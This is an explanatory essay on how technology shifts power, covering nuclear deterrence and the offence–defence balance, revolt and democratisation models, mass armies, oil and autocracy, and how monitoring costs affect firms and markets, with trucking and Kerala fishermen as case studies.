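Jervis argued that nuclear weapons have much the same effect as a strong defence, even though they seem to give attackers an extreme advantage because no country can reliably protect its cities from them. An attack makes no sense if the victim can destroy the attacker afterwards.

In Fearon's condition, this works through the cost of war. If retaliation would do damage worth ten times the province, even an attacker sure to win the province would end up with 1 − 10 = −9. More generally, *p*₁ − *p*₂ can't exceed 1, so peace meets the condition whenever the two costs add up to more than 1, whatever the odds of winning.

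Retaliation can deter an attack even if it isn't certain. A ruined country gains little by destroying its attacker, so the attacker may doubt that it would retaliate. But if the damage would be ten times the value of the province the attacker wants, any chance of retaliation above one in ten makes the expected damage greater than the value of the province.

This works only if the weapons survive the first strike. Suppose whoever strikes first can destroy nearly all of the other side's missiles on the ground. The attacker then suffers little, and the outcome depends almost entirely on who strikes first. If *p*₁ is 0.95, *p*₂ is 0.05 and the attacker's cost is only 0.1, A and B would each need 0.85 of the province to refrain from striking. Two countries content with what they had could fight simply because each feared the other would strike first.

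Small differences in design can decide whether a force survives an attack. If two rivals each have 100 single-warhead missiles in underground silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads, an attacker that fires everything destroys 50 silos. The victim then has 50 missiles left and the attacker has none. If each missile instead carries ten warheads that can hit separate targets, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep the other 80. Jervis therefore feared that missiles with multiple warheads could recreate the doubly dangerous world. Bombers were already vulnerable in the 1950s, and he suspected that the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how much this favoured striking first.

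Submarines avoid the problem because a missile fired from one submarine is of little use against another hidden at sea. An attacker has to find it first, which takes sonar and hunting vessels. A country that wants to reassure its rival can choose not to build these, although it may need them to protect its shipping.

By the same reasoning, an anti-missile system around cities threatens peace if it lets a country attack without fear of retaliation, even though it looks harmless. Some supporters of arms control therefore opposed such systems around cities but favoured them around missile silos.

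Jervis expected secure nuclear forces to be cheap. When he wrote, the United States spent less than 1 percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack, and a country with enough submarines had no military need to match its rival's missiles. Yet the combined American and Soviet stockpiles grew to more than 60,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. He had foreseen two reasons this might happen. Governments could treat the number of missiles as a sign of resolve, and planners could imagine a limited nuclear war in which the side with more weapons would wear the other down. He thought the United States could weaken the beliefs behind both ideas by rejecting them.

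Deterrence also doesn't prevent every war. A threat of mutual destruction is credible in defence of the homeland but much less so over a distant ally or a border skirmish, so smaller wars can continue. Fearon's condition also covers only deliberate attacks, not false alarms, which are especially dangerous when leaders believe they must launch their missiles quickly or lose them.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

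The odds can depend on how many weapons each side has, as well as on the kind of weapon. A common measure, used in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998), divides the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) showed that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, even if they keep using the same kinds of weapons.

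One of their models concerns software flaws. An attacker can break in through a flaw only if the defender hasn't found and repaired it. Suppose a program has ten flaws and each side finds *k* of them at random. Each flaw the attacker finds has a (10 − *k*)/10 chance of being unknown to the defender, so the attacker can expect *k*(10 − *k*)/10 usable flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can expect to use |
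|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

In every row of the table, the two sides are equally good at searching. At first, further searching helps the attacker, because there are many flaws and the two sides mostly find different ones. Past the halfway point it helps the defender, who has now found most of what the attacker finds. The result assumes that programmers don't add new flaws during the search. If they added flaws faster than the defender could find them, the defender might never catch up. If both sides used similar tools and tended to find the same flaws, the defender would do better than the table suggests.

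Land invasions can follow the same pattern. Suppose that a front has ten points with room for one division at each, and that an attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. The defender has to spread its force evenly over all ten points. If each side has one division, the attacker sends its division to a single point, meets 0.1 of a division, loses 0.2, and gets 0.8 through. If each side has two, the attacker sends one division to each of two points, loses 0.4 of a division at each, and gets 1.2 divisions through. If each side has five, the defender has half a division at every point, so the attacker loses its whole force and gets nothing through.

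Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to Normandy in 1944, where the Allies kept the Germans unsure where the landings would come and outnumbered them on the chosen beaches. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both armies had been much larger, Germany could have defended every plausible landing site more easily. The Allies could not have used all their extra men, because Sword Beach was already congested.

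Defence catches up with attack only if it can eventually cover every opening, which may not be possible against missiles. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target, about five of ten missiles will get past ten interceptors, and about fifty of a hundred will get past a hundred. A ship that could survive five hits probably couldn't survive fifty. Adding more interceptors may not stop the remaining missiles, because interceptors get in one another's way.

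An analyst therefore can't say whether a weapon helps attackers without specifying how much of it each side will have. Even then, these models cover only Jervis's question about money. Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately leave out the advantage of moving first, which Fearon's condition requires. A country that would do badly in a long war might still gain a great deal from a surprise attack.

### Can anyone measure the balance in advance?

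Experts have a poor record of judging whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Most European leaders misjudged this before 1914, and the French expected another deadlock in 1940. After the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, the first studies concluded that missiles costing $20,000 had given defenders an advantage over tanks costing half a million dollars. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis decided that no firm judgment was possible.

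Armies with the same hardware can get very different results. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how armies use their weapons matters more than which weapons they have. In March 1918, German troops broke through British lines on a front where similar weapons had produced years of deadlock, largely because they used new tactics against a badly organised defence. In July 1944, a British attack near Caen failed against a deep, well-prepared German defence, even though the British had far more tanks and aircraft. Someone who looked only at the weapons might have predicted both battles wrongly.

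One reply is to hold skill constant and ask what a technology would do for two competent armies. This isolates the effect of a weapon, but the answer may be a poor guide to a war between armies of unequal skill. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, frames the question in terms of a balance that includes human factors as well as technology and geography. Including skill should make the balance better at predicting battles, but it also makes it less a property of the technology.

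Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, raised a more serious objection. He examined railways, the artillery and small-arms revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons, and concluded that technology occasionally favours attack or defence, but that leaders' beliefs about the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. If he is right, better measurement of the balance would not help much. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, had argued nearly the opposite, that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Fearon's account of 1914 lies between the two, since it allows that beliefs about striking first mattered but does not treat them as the whole cause.

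Glaser and Kaufmann replied that sceptics had exaggerated how hard the offence-defence balance is to measure. A planner can estimate the cost of taking a particular piece of territory from a particular opponent, which is much easier than deciding whether tanks favour attack everywhere.

*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects to treating the lack of a long-run trend in conflict deaths as a sign that the balance between attack and defence rarely changes, because deaths don't measure that balance. A weapon that makes destruction easy may also make leaders reluctant to start a war, as nuclear deterrence shows. In the model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a shift towards defence can leave states worse off. A strong defensive advantage is best for them, but a moderate advantage for attackers is worse than a large one. When attackers have a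 large advantage, wars are likely but short and fairly cheap, whereas with a moderate one, states pay for heavy armaments to keep the peace, and the wars that still occur are large.

The precision the stability test needs depends on the cost of war. When retaliation would cost ten times the prize, no plausible error in the odds changes the result, so it hardly matters that nobody can measure them. With conventional weapons and costs of 0.15 each, odds of 0.7 and 0.3 rule out peace while 0.6 and 0.4 allow it, and few military planners could confidently tell those two cases apart before a war.

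## Whether rulers need the consent of the ruled

A ruler controls the army, the courts and the treasury, so his subjects can seldom deter him as a rival state would. Their power comes mostly from being able to withhold the taxes, work and soldiers he needs. People who object can hide the harvest, strike, leave, desert or revolt. To test whether a distribution of power is stable, one can ask whether the ruler could get each thing he needs elsewhere, and how much a refusal would harm him and the people who refuse.

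Rulers can depend entirely on people's labour without needing their consent, as slave-owners do. The Black Death of the 1340s made labour scarce across much of Europe, and in England serfdom faded over the following century or so as lords competed for tenants. In much of eastern Europe, lords later responded to a labour shortage by binding peasants more tightly to the land. Historians still dispute why the regions diverged, but it mattered a great deal whether peasants could leave for another lord and whether lords could act together to stop them. Similarly, a tax collector can take grain from a barn whether or not the farmer agrees.

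### When revolt pays

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, reduce the threat of revolt to one inequality. A small elite takes a share θ of the country's income and the citizens live on the rest, 1 − θ. If they revolt they win, but the fighting destroys a share µ of the income, so they have 1 − µ to divide. Revolt pays if 1 − µ is more than 1 − θ, which means

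θ > µ.

If the elite takes a share of 0.6, the citizens keep 0.4. A revolt that destroys 0.5 would leave them with 0.5, so they would gain by revolting and the threat is real. If a revolt would destroy 0.8, they would be left with only 0.2, and the elite can ignore the threat.

Technology can change both numbers. Farmers who drive out a landlord can plant again in spring, so their revolt may destroy little. An economy that depends on foreign credit and on engineers who can emigrate may lose far more in a revolt. Better weapons for the elite also raise µ if they make the fighting more destructive.

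The elite can prevent a revolt by transferring income to the citizens. When µ is 0.5, a transfer of only 0.1 of the country's income is enough to make revolting no longer worthwhile. If the elite is a tenth of the population and taxes waste nothing, a 20 percent tax on all incomes, paid back equally to everyone, achieves this, because the citizens pay 0.08 of the country's income and get back 0.18. Real taxes discourage work and encourage evasion, and if they waste too much, no tax rate will prevent the revolt. If they waste less than that, the threat of revolt changes policy without a revolt taking place, so rulers may be quite afraid of revolt even in a country that has none.

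The inequality treats the citizens as a single actor, which they seldom are. Those who stay at home share the gains of a successful revolt without facing the risk of prison or death that participants do. *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?* (Apolte 2010) criticises the theory for predicting what a group will do from what would benefit the group.

Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge the collective-action problem and describe how rebels get round it, most often by keeping the rewards for those who join. The Viet Minh gave land to peasants who cooperated, even though its Communist leaders favoured collective farms. Suppose a country has 1,000 people with an average annual income of 1, and the elite receives 600 of the total. A revolt destroys half of the elite's income and leaves 300 for the rebels, while everyone else keeps their own income. If 300 rebels are enough to win, each gains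 1, and joining makes sense for anyone who values the risk and effort at less than a year's average income. If victory takes 600 rebels, each gains only 0.5.

Rewards alone don't determine whether people revolt, because nobody will join if each person expects the others to stay at home. Obedience and revolt can both be equilibria in the same country with the same weapons. Organised protest also tends to be brief, because people get tired and need to earn a living.

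### Why a promise is not enough

In 1381, rebels from Essex and Kent marched on London, angry about a poll tax and about lords who were trying to reassert old powers over them. They entered the Tower and killed the Archbishop of Canterbury. The fourteen-year-old king, Richard II, met them and agreed to abolish villeinage, the English form of serfdom. After most of the rebels had gone home, he revoked the pardons he had granted, and the authorities executed surviving leaders. He claimed that promises made under threat had no force in law.

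Acemoglu and Robinson use the episode to explain why a ruler under threat might have to give up power as well as money. Suppose, for example, that the citizens live on 0.4 of national income, that a revolt would give them 0.5 every year for ever, and that they give each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before. All later years together then count nine times as much as this one, so revolt is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. An elite that actually handed over an extra 0.1 every year would match this.

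Suppose the citizens expect the payments to stop as soon as the crowd goes home. The later years are then worth only 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 to them, so the elite would have to raise the citizens' income this year to 1.4 to prevent a revolt. That is more than the whole country produces, so even giving away everything for a year would not be enough.

The elite's promises are more believable if the citizens can organise again. Suppose the elite can transfer at most 0.3 in any year, which brings the citizens to 0.7, and does so whenever they are organised. The citizens will then accept the transfers without the vote if they expect to be organised in at least 26 percent of future years. Oddly, this means people have good reason to insist on the vote when they can rarely threaten the elite, because they cannot count on later threats to secure the money.

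Unlike a promise, the vote gives the decision to the people who benefit from it. Acemoglu and Robinson compare it to a customer giving a trader a post-dated cheque instead of promising to pay later. If voters transfer 0.3 every year, the citizens can expect 7, which is more than the 5 they would get from revolt. The elite keeps 0.3 a year instead of losing everything.

Elites can take the vote back, but only if soldiers and officials go along with it, and everyone will notice. Argentina nevertheless switched between democracy and dictatorship through most of the twentieth century. Voters also find it hard to make a credible promise to the rich that taxes will stay moderate. South Africa's African National Congress seems to have understood this in 1994. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, its leaders hoped to fall short of the two-thirds majority that would have let them rewrite the constitution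 alone. *A Theory of Political Transitions*, an earlier paper by Acemoglu and Robinson, concludes that democracy consolidates at intermediate levels of inequality.

The elite can also fight. In the example, democracy leaves it 0.3 a year, worth 3 in all. A crackdown that cost it a full year's income but permanently ended the threat would leave it 0.6 in every later year, worth 5.4. If a failed crackdown means losing everything, the elite does better on average by cracking down whenever the chance of success is above 3/5.4, or about 56 percent. That chance depends heavily on whether the soldiers obey.

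### Soldiers and votes

In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed measuring how much rulers depend on soldiers by the military participation ratio, the share of the population that a state uses for war. He argued that a high ratio tends to make a society more equal, because rulers have to offer something to the people who fight for them. The Intelligence Curse retells an ancient example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield in chariots. Iron could arm large numbers of infantry, and economic inequality fell. But iron didn't produce political equality everywhere, since it also armed the infantry of the Assyrian empire.

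Better numbers exist for modern Europe and its rivals. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) compiles army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table covers the years when those powers were at war.

| Century | Average army | Average share of population under arms | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% | 19.0% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% | 8.2% |
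| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% | 16.1% |

Armies grew fivefold between the 17th century and the 19th, but the average military participation ratio hardly changed. It doubled only in the 20th century, mostly because of the two world wars. The highest 17th-century figure, 19 percent, is for Sweden in 1632, whose army was full of foreigners. The next highest for that century is 5.6 percent.

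Onorato and colleagues attribute the mass army to railways. Before railways, soldiers' food had to be carried or taken from the land they crossed, so an army of a million would quickly have starved. France made the first major military use of railways in Italy in 1859. In wars after that date, the great powers' armies were on average about 2 million larger than before, and the share of people under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. After accounting for track length, the jump in army size after 1859 almost disappeared, but about half of the jump in the share under arms remained, so railways may not explain all of the rise in that share.

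Onorato and colleagues present evidence that governments facing military threats tended to nationalise railways but not to build more of them. This counts against the possibility that states built railways because they already wanted large armies. They also compare Britain's army with its navy, which had no use for trains. Between 1813 and 1917 the number of sailors grew by a little over 150 percent and the number of soldiers by 1,231 percent. Trench warfare on the Continent would also have made the army grow faster than the navy, so the comparison supports the idea that railways made larger armies possible but doesn't prove it.

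Army sizes show no general jump after 1789, although many historians and political scientists date the mass army to the French Revolution, which declared that the whole nation owed service. France had 732,000 men in its army in 1794, twice its earlier peak of 1747, but its army of 1918 was 6.6 times as large as Napoleon's in 1812. Eloranta and Hoffman, in *Cliometric Approaches to War*, still hold that the Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars changed the nature of warfare. This can also be right, since armies can fight differently without being much larger.

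The decline of mass armies since about 1970 is harder to explain. Onorato and colleagues link it to missiles and other precise long-range weapons, and countries with cruise missiles fielded smaller armies. But their calculations give similar results for nuclear weapons, great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and the link with cruise missiles disappears when both world wars are left out.

None of this tests whether mass armies brought political rights. Onorato and colleagues instead ask whether political rights help states to mobilise, and find that the great powers put about 1.3 percentage points more of their people under arms when they were democracies. People may fight more willingly for a state in which they can vote. Governments may also give the vote to people they have to call up, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

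A mass army is neither necessary for a wide franchise nor enough to produce one. Britain gave the vote to all adult men and most women over thirty in 1918, two years after it introduced conscription. But Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1813 and kept a franchise weighted by wealth until 1918. Japan introduced it in 1873, half a century before all its men could vote, and Russia in 1874, when it had no parliament. White men could vote throughout the United States by the late 1840s, although its peacetime army was tiny.

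Conscription explains part of this, because a ruler who can force men to serve doesn't have to offer them the vote. But his power to force them is limited. *Drafting the Great Army* (Rouanet and Piano, 2023) describes widespread draft evasion under Napoleon, worse in some parts of France than in others. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers sent to suppress the crowds joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Arming a large part of the population gives the state more force, but it also makes it much more dangerous for the ruler if soldiers refuse orders.

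Democracy spread to southern Europe, Latin America and much of eastern Europe after 1970, even as mass armies shrank. This suggests that political rights did not depend mainly on the need for soldiers. But governments there still needed people to work and pay taxes, so a harder test of whether rights depend on rulers needing the ruled would be a country whose rulers could also do without much of that labour and tax revenue.

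### Oil and rulers who need little from their people

An oil state comes close, because a few thousand workers, many of them foreign, can produce most of its revenue, and the government can keep taxes low. By the revolt condition alone, oil should make rulers less safe, since it increases the prize for overthrowing them. But oil also pays for police and favours. In the earlier example, the elite could not stop a revolt with a single payment, because the citizens needed an extra sum equal to a year's national income. A ruler with a large enough oil fund could pay it. When protests brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt in early 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and jobs.

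The political scientist Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He found that states that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, including outside the Middle East. But such a study mainly compares different countries, so other differences between them could explain the result. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and some of them might have kept it an absolute monarchy even without oil.

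Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800. If oil props up autocrats, a country should become less democratic, or stop becoming more so, as its oil income rises. They found no such systematic tendency. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other resources, they judged that 45 had benefited politically or been unaffected and only eight might have suffered.

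Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The big oil change*, using the same data and much the same methods but allowing the effect of oil to change around 1980. They did this because hardly any rulers lived on oil money for most of the two centuries Haber and Menaldo studied, so those years provide little evidence about its effect. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies also kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments then took control in a wave of nationalisations that peaked between 1973 and 1976.

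Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. The gap is fivefold if only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers. The effect also appears when each country is compared with itself over time, and it holds for any dividing year from 1982 to 1990.

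Andersen and Ross also object to the count of 53 countries. Most of those countries did become more democratic, but countries without oil democratized more over the same period. Looking only at the oil producers therefore can't show how oil affected democracy.

Their reply is convincing on timing and on the need for a comparison group, but less conclusive about the cause. They compare countries that already produced significant oil in 1960 with all the others, and six of the eleven producers are on the Persian Gulf. If something else about the Gulf, such as foreign support for its monarchies, kept it out of the worldwide move to democracy after 1980, the comparison would wrongly attribute some of that difference to oil. Comparing each country with itself over time removes differences that never change, but not a regional influence that begins to matter only in the 1980s. Still, the effect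 appeared at about the time governments began to receive the money, as one would expect if independence from taxpayers protects autocrats.

Norway, the usual counterexample, refutes the claim that oil requires autocracy. It had had a constitution since 1814 and votes for all adult men and women since 1913, more than half a century before drillers found the Ekofisk field in the North Sea in 1969. The oil revenue went to a government that voters could dismiss, and parliament decided how much to spend and save. Norway is not an exception to Andersen and Ross's claim, which is about autocracies that fail to become democratic.

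Democracy can fail even where it predates state ownership of oil. Venezuela had elected governments from 1958 and nationalised its oil in 1976, but after 1999 Hugo Chávez and his successor gradually dismantled its democracy, for many years with the help of oil money. Venezuela's democracy was newer than Norway's when the state took over the industry, and its economy depended far more on oil. So few democracies have later become rich in oil that nobody can say how much of Norway's success came from its institutions and how much from its other sources of income.

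Norway's government still needs Norwegians. It taxes their wages and spending heavily, employs them in its hospitals and schools, and conscripts some of them. Although Norway's voters have kept control of an oil-rich state, their history doesn't show that voters could keep control of a state that needed neither their taxes nor their work, which is the prospect The Intelligence Curse describes.

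## Whether agreements can be checked and enforced

Loans, treaties, taxes and jobs all involve promises that somebody could gain by breaking. Whether people keep them depends largely on how soon the other parties find out about a breach, and on how much money and effort it takes to make and enforce the agreement. A technology can change either of these.

### How long cheating can go unseen

In the raiding game, a victim knew about a raid at once and retaliated the next season. Much cheating is harder to notice. Suppose the neighbours have made peace, but either could steal from the other's flock at night, and the owner would find out only when he counted his animals. With the same payoffs as before, the thief gets 8 a season for *k* seasons, until the count, and then the peace ends and both get 2 a season for ever. If *k* is 1, this is the original game.

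Peace holds if it is worth at least as much as stealing until discovery and fighting afterwards:

6/(1 − *w*) ≥ 8(1 − *w*ᵏ)/(1 − *w*) + 2*w*ᵏ/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying through by (1 − *w*) gives 6 ≥ 8 − 6*w*ᵏ, so

*w*ᵏ ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 2) ≈ 0.33.

The threshold is the same as in the original game, but now the weight on the next season has to reach it when raised to the power *k*, the delay in seasons. At a weight of 0.8, a delay of four seasons gives 0.41, which is enough, but a delay of five gives 0.328, which is just too little.

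| Weight on the next season | Longest delay if cheating brings 8 | Longest delay if cheating brings 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 season | Peace fails even at 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 seasons | 2 seasons |
| 0.9 | 10 seasons | 5 seasons |
| 0.95 | 21 seasons | 11 seasons |

A technology that exposes cheating sooner can therefore make an arrangement viable without changing anyone's values. If a new kind of tally lets the neighbours count their flocks every four seasons instead of every five, peace becomes an equilibrium even though they are as greedy and impatient as before.

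Keeping the tally must not reduce the payoffs much, though. If it takes 0.5 a season from each of them, a peaceful season is worth only 5.5, while a thief who stops keeping his own tally still gets 8. The threshold rises to 2.5/6, or 0.417. A delay of four seasons no longer meets it, so the tally would have to cut the delay to three.

Checking at random can do better than checking on a schedule. Suppose a thief has the same chance of being caught in every season. If people give each season 0.8 times the weight of the one before, a chance of one in eight is enough to keep the peace, even though a thief would last eight seasons on average. Some thieves would be caught almost immediately and lose the peace, and these early losses count for more than later ones because people discount the future.

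False alarms make the task harder. If one honest season in ten looks like theft, and every alarm ends the peace for good, the chance that a real theft raises an alarm has to rise from 0.125 to 0.275. The neighbours may also be unable to tell who cheated, or whether anyone did. Two villages that share a lake may see only that the catch is poor, which could mean that either of them overfished or that the fish had a bad year. In *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025), enough patience makes cooperation possible when everyone sees what the others do. Cooperation may be limited in a game where the players see only one of two possible signals and can't tell from it who cheated.

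The discussion so far has assumed that one breach ends the peace for ever. Shorter punishments can also work, but they must last longer when a breach takes longer to notice. At a weight of 0.8, one season of raiding deters a theft that the owner notices at once, but a theft noticed after three seasons requires three seasons of raiding, and one noticed after four requires six. *On the Effectiveness of Punishments in a Repeated Epidemic Dissemination Game* (2013) reaches a similar result for computers that pass messages on to one another. The punishments that different members impose need to overlap for roughly as long as the slowest report of a breach takes to arrive. In a very reliable network, punishment by the victim alone has little effect, presumably because the cheat still gets its messages from everyone else. Punishment by every member that learns of the breach avoids this problem.

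In a large society most people deal with strangers, so they will be deterred from cheating only if they expect their next partners to know about it. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) studies games like the raiding game, played between strangers who see a few facts about each other's past. Cooperation can last only in the milder versions of the game if players see just whether earlier meetings ended in conflict, but it can last in all versions if they see how a person behaved towards partners who were cooperating. A record of conflicts alone doesn't distinguish a person who defended himself from the one who attacked him. A technology that only produces more records may therefore do less for trust than one that records who started each conflict.

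The 1963 nuclear test ban covered roughly the tests that outsiders could detect. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the air, under water and in space, where detection was fairly reliable. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections to tell small explosions from earthquakes.

Delay also limits organisations. Many East India Company officials came home rich in the 18th century, when a letter from Calcutta took around half a year to reach London. The company's directors therefore needed about a year to learn of a fraud in Bengal and have an order carried out there.

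### Why firms exist, and what cheaper agreements do to them

A buyer and a seller who trust each other completely still have to find each other and agree on terms. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) asked why firms exist, with so many people working under a boss, if markets coordinate work so well. His answer was that using the market is expensive, because of these transaction costs and the cost of checking and enforcing each deal. A factory owner could hire a different mechanic for every repair, but he would have to find each one and haggle over each price. It is often cheaper to make one agreement with a mechanic, who does whatever repairs the owner asks for, within limits, in return for a wage.

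Coase argued that a single giant firm doesn't do everything mainly because directing people gets harder as their number grows. A firm grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task from someone else.

Suppose buying any task on the market costs a firm 20 on top of the price, and organising its first task in-house costs 1, its second 2, and so on. The firm will do 20 tasks itself and buy the rest. If contracting gets cheaper and this extra cost falls to 10, the firm will keep only 10 tasks. If supervision gets cheaper instead, so that each in-house task costs half as much to organise, it will do 40. A technology that halves both costs leaves the firm at 20 tasks.

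Cheaper contracting favours markets, while cheaper supervision favours large organisations, and many technologies provide both. Coase expected the telephone to enlarge firms by making distant staff easier to direct, but to shrink them if it cut the cost of using the market by more than the cost of directing staff. Knowing that a technology improves communication is therefore not enough to work out whether firms will grow or shrink.

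Ride-hailing apps let a company contract with thousands of independent drivers, one ride at a time, while monitoring each driver more closely than most employers monitor their staff. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay arguing that transaction costs shape institutions in general, treats the spread of these apps as a small change of regime. By its account, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and control of the market passed from a public commission to competing private platforms. The essay overstates the loss of public control. New York's commission still licenses the cars and drivers that the platforms use, and in 2018 the city capped the number of new licences.

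### Truck drivers and on-board computers

American trucking gives a better test, because a monitoring device spread through the industry between two large surveys. Some drivers own their trucks, while others drive company trucks. Baker and Hubbard argued in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004) that each arrangement solves one problem and leaves another.

A company used to know little about a truck on the road except whether it arrived on time. A driver could speed, wear out the engine and spend the time he saved on a long break. A driver who owns the truck pays for the wear, so he has a reason to take care of it. But when the company tries to find a return load for a truck far from home, often at the last minute, an owner who dislikes the load can bargain or drive away. A company driver can quit, but then he has to leave the truck behind and find his own way home.

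Almost no trucks had on-board computers in 1987. The simplest kind, which cost about $500 in 1992, recorded speed, acceleration and fuel use. These computers let a company check how its employees drove, but a driver who owned his truck could still refuse a load. Baker and Hubbard therefore predicted that the computers would lead companies to use fewer drivers who owned their trucks, especially on long trips, where drivers can save the most time by speeding.

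Baker and Hubbard tested this with US census surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987 and 35,204 in 1992. The share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6 percent to 10.1 percent. Among trucks that usually worked more than 200 miles from base, it fell from 21.1 percent to 13.9 percent. The surveys didn't follow the same trucks, so they sorted the trucks into narrow groups, such as long-distance hauls of food in refrigerated trailers from California, and compared each group with itself five years earlier. Their main estimates use the 426 groups that had both owner-drivers and other drivers in both years. Driver ownership fell most in the groups that adopted the most computers, and the link was stronger on long hauls.

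Companies that were already switching to employee drivers might have bought computers because of the switch. To check, Baker and Hubbard used differences in computer adoption that came from the type of cargo. Firms that carried petroleum or chemicals, for instance, had reasons to install computers that were unrelated to who owned the truck. This method gave a larger estimated effect than the simple comparison. Baker and Hubbard attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall in driver ownership to the computers.

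Fuel use also fits Baker and Hubbard's explanation, though less firmly. On long hauls, the simple recorders were associated with an extra 0.29 miles per gallon for company drivers but only 0.13 for owners, who already had a reason to drive well. The difference was only weakly significant. The ownership results also have weaknesses. For short hauls, the estimates were the opposite of what they predicted, which they attribute to how they grouped the trucks. A simpler calculation using all 3,676 groups found a small effect that could have been zero, but nearly half of those groups had no owner-drivers in either year and so could not lose any.

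The same device could also lead firms to contract work out. In a companion study, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard looked at whether businesses with goods to move used their own trucks or hired a carrier. Features that improved drivers' incentives favoured using a firm's own trucks, while those that helped direct trucks to where they were needed favoured hiring a carrier.

Baker and Hubbard's mechanism may also apply to states. Rulers who could not watch their tax collectors often sold the right to collect a tax, as Rome and pre-revolutionary France did. Like a driver who owns his truck, the buyer had a strong reason to work hard because he kept the proceeds. We would expect better records to favour salaried officials. The trucking study makes this more plausible but doesn't test it. Courts enforce a truck company's contracts and its drivers can leave for a competitor, but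 a ruler may face no court and his subjects may have nowhere to go. The computers also changed the mix of company-owned and driver-owned trucks without eliminating either, and drivers still owned one truck in ten in 1992.

### Fishermen and mobile phones

On the morning of 14 January 1997, eleven sardine boats at the market in Badagara, Kerala, India, found no buyers and dumped their catch in the sea. At other markets within 15 kilometres, sardines cost nearly 10 rupees a kilogram and 27 buyers were about to go home without enough fish. Jensen estimated in *The Digital Provide* (2007) that an average boat arriving at Badagara that day gave up as much as 3,400 rupees by not going to a neighbouring market.

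Before mobile phones arrived, every boat in Jensen's survey sold its catch at its home market. Fishermen at sea couldn't learn the prices on shore, and because the markets were open for only about three hours, a boat could rarely visit more than one. A fisherman who tried another market at random would have paid for the fuel and might have found a worse price, so selling at home was an equilibrium.

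Phone companies opened service in three parts of northern Kerala in January 1997, July 1998 and May 2000, and the signal reached 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing units every week from September 1996 to May 2001, so he could compare a region that had just got phone service with regions that did not yet have it.

| | Before phones | After phones |
|---|---|---|
| Boats selling outside their local market | 0% | 30–40% |
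| Typical spread of prices between markets, relative to the average price | 62–69% | 14% or less |
| Boats unable to sell their catch | 5–8% | 0% |
| Pairs of markets whose prices differed by more than the cost of travel | 54–60% | 3–8% |

The changes came within weeks of phones arriving in each region, and regions without phones changed little. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8 percent on average, and consumer prices fell by about 4 percent. Even boats without phones earned more, because boats with phones took their fish elsewhere when the local catch was large.

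Phones could have changed prices in other ways, for example by helping buyers to collude. Jensen could not rule this out directly. But when he predicted prices only from how much fish the boats moved between markets, the predicted gap between the highest and lowest price fell by 4.4 rupees, close to the 5-rupee fall he observed. Other researchers have since questioned how much Kerala's fishermen use phones to find the best price. Jensen has stronger evidence about where boats sold their fish and what happened to prices than about what people said on the phone.

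The phones also let fishermen make a new kind of agreement, in which they called several buyers and committed to a price while still at sea. Either side could have broken the deal once the boat landed, but both fishermen and buyers told Jensen that this was extremely rare, largely because they needed a good reputation. The phones made deals easier to reach, and the prospect of future business enforced them, as it does for the neighbours in the raiding game.

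In Coase's terms, lower contracting costs here favoured the market. Separate local markets nearly merged into one without anyone owning or directing it. This supports the idea that better communication can join many small traders over a wide area without a central authority. But the gains were probably unusually large, because sardines spoil within a day and nobody could store them. Jensen expected smaller gains for goods that keep, such as grain. The phones would also have helped less if fishermen had been obliged to sell to buyers they owed money to, as happens in some fisheries, but those in his study said they had no such ties.

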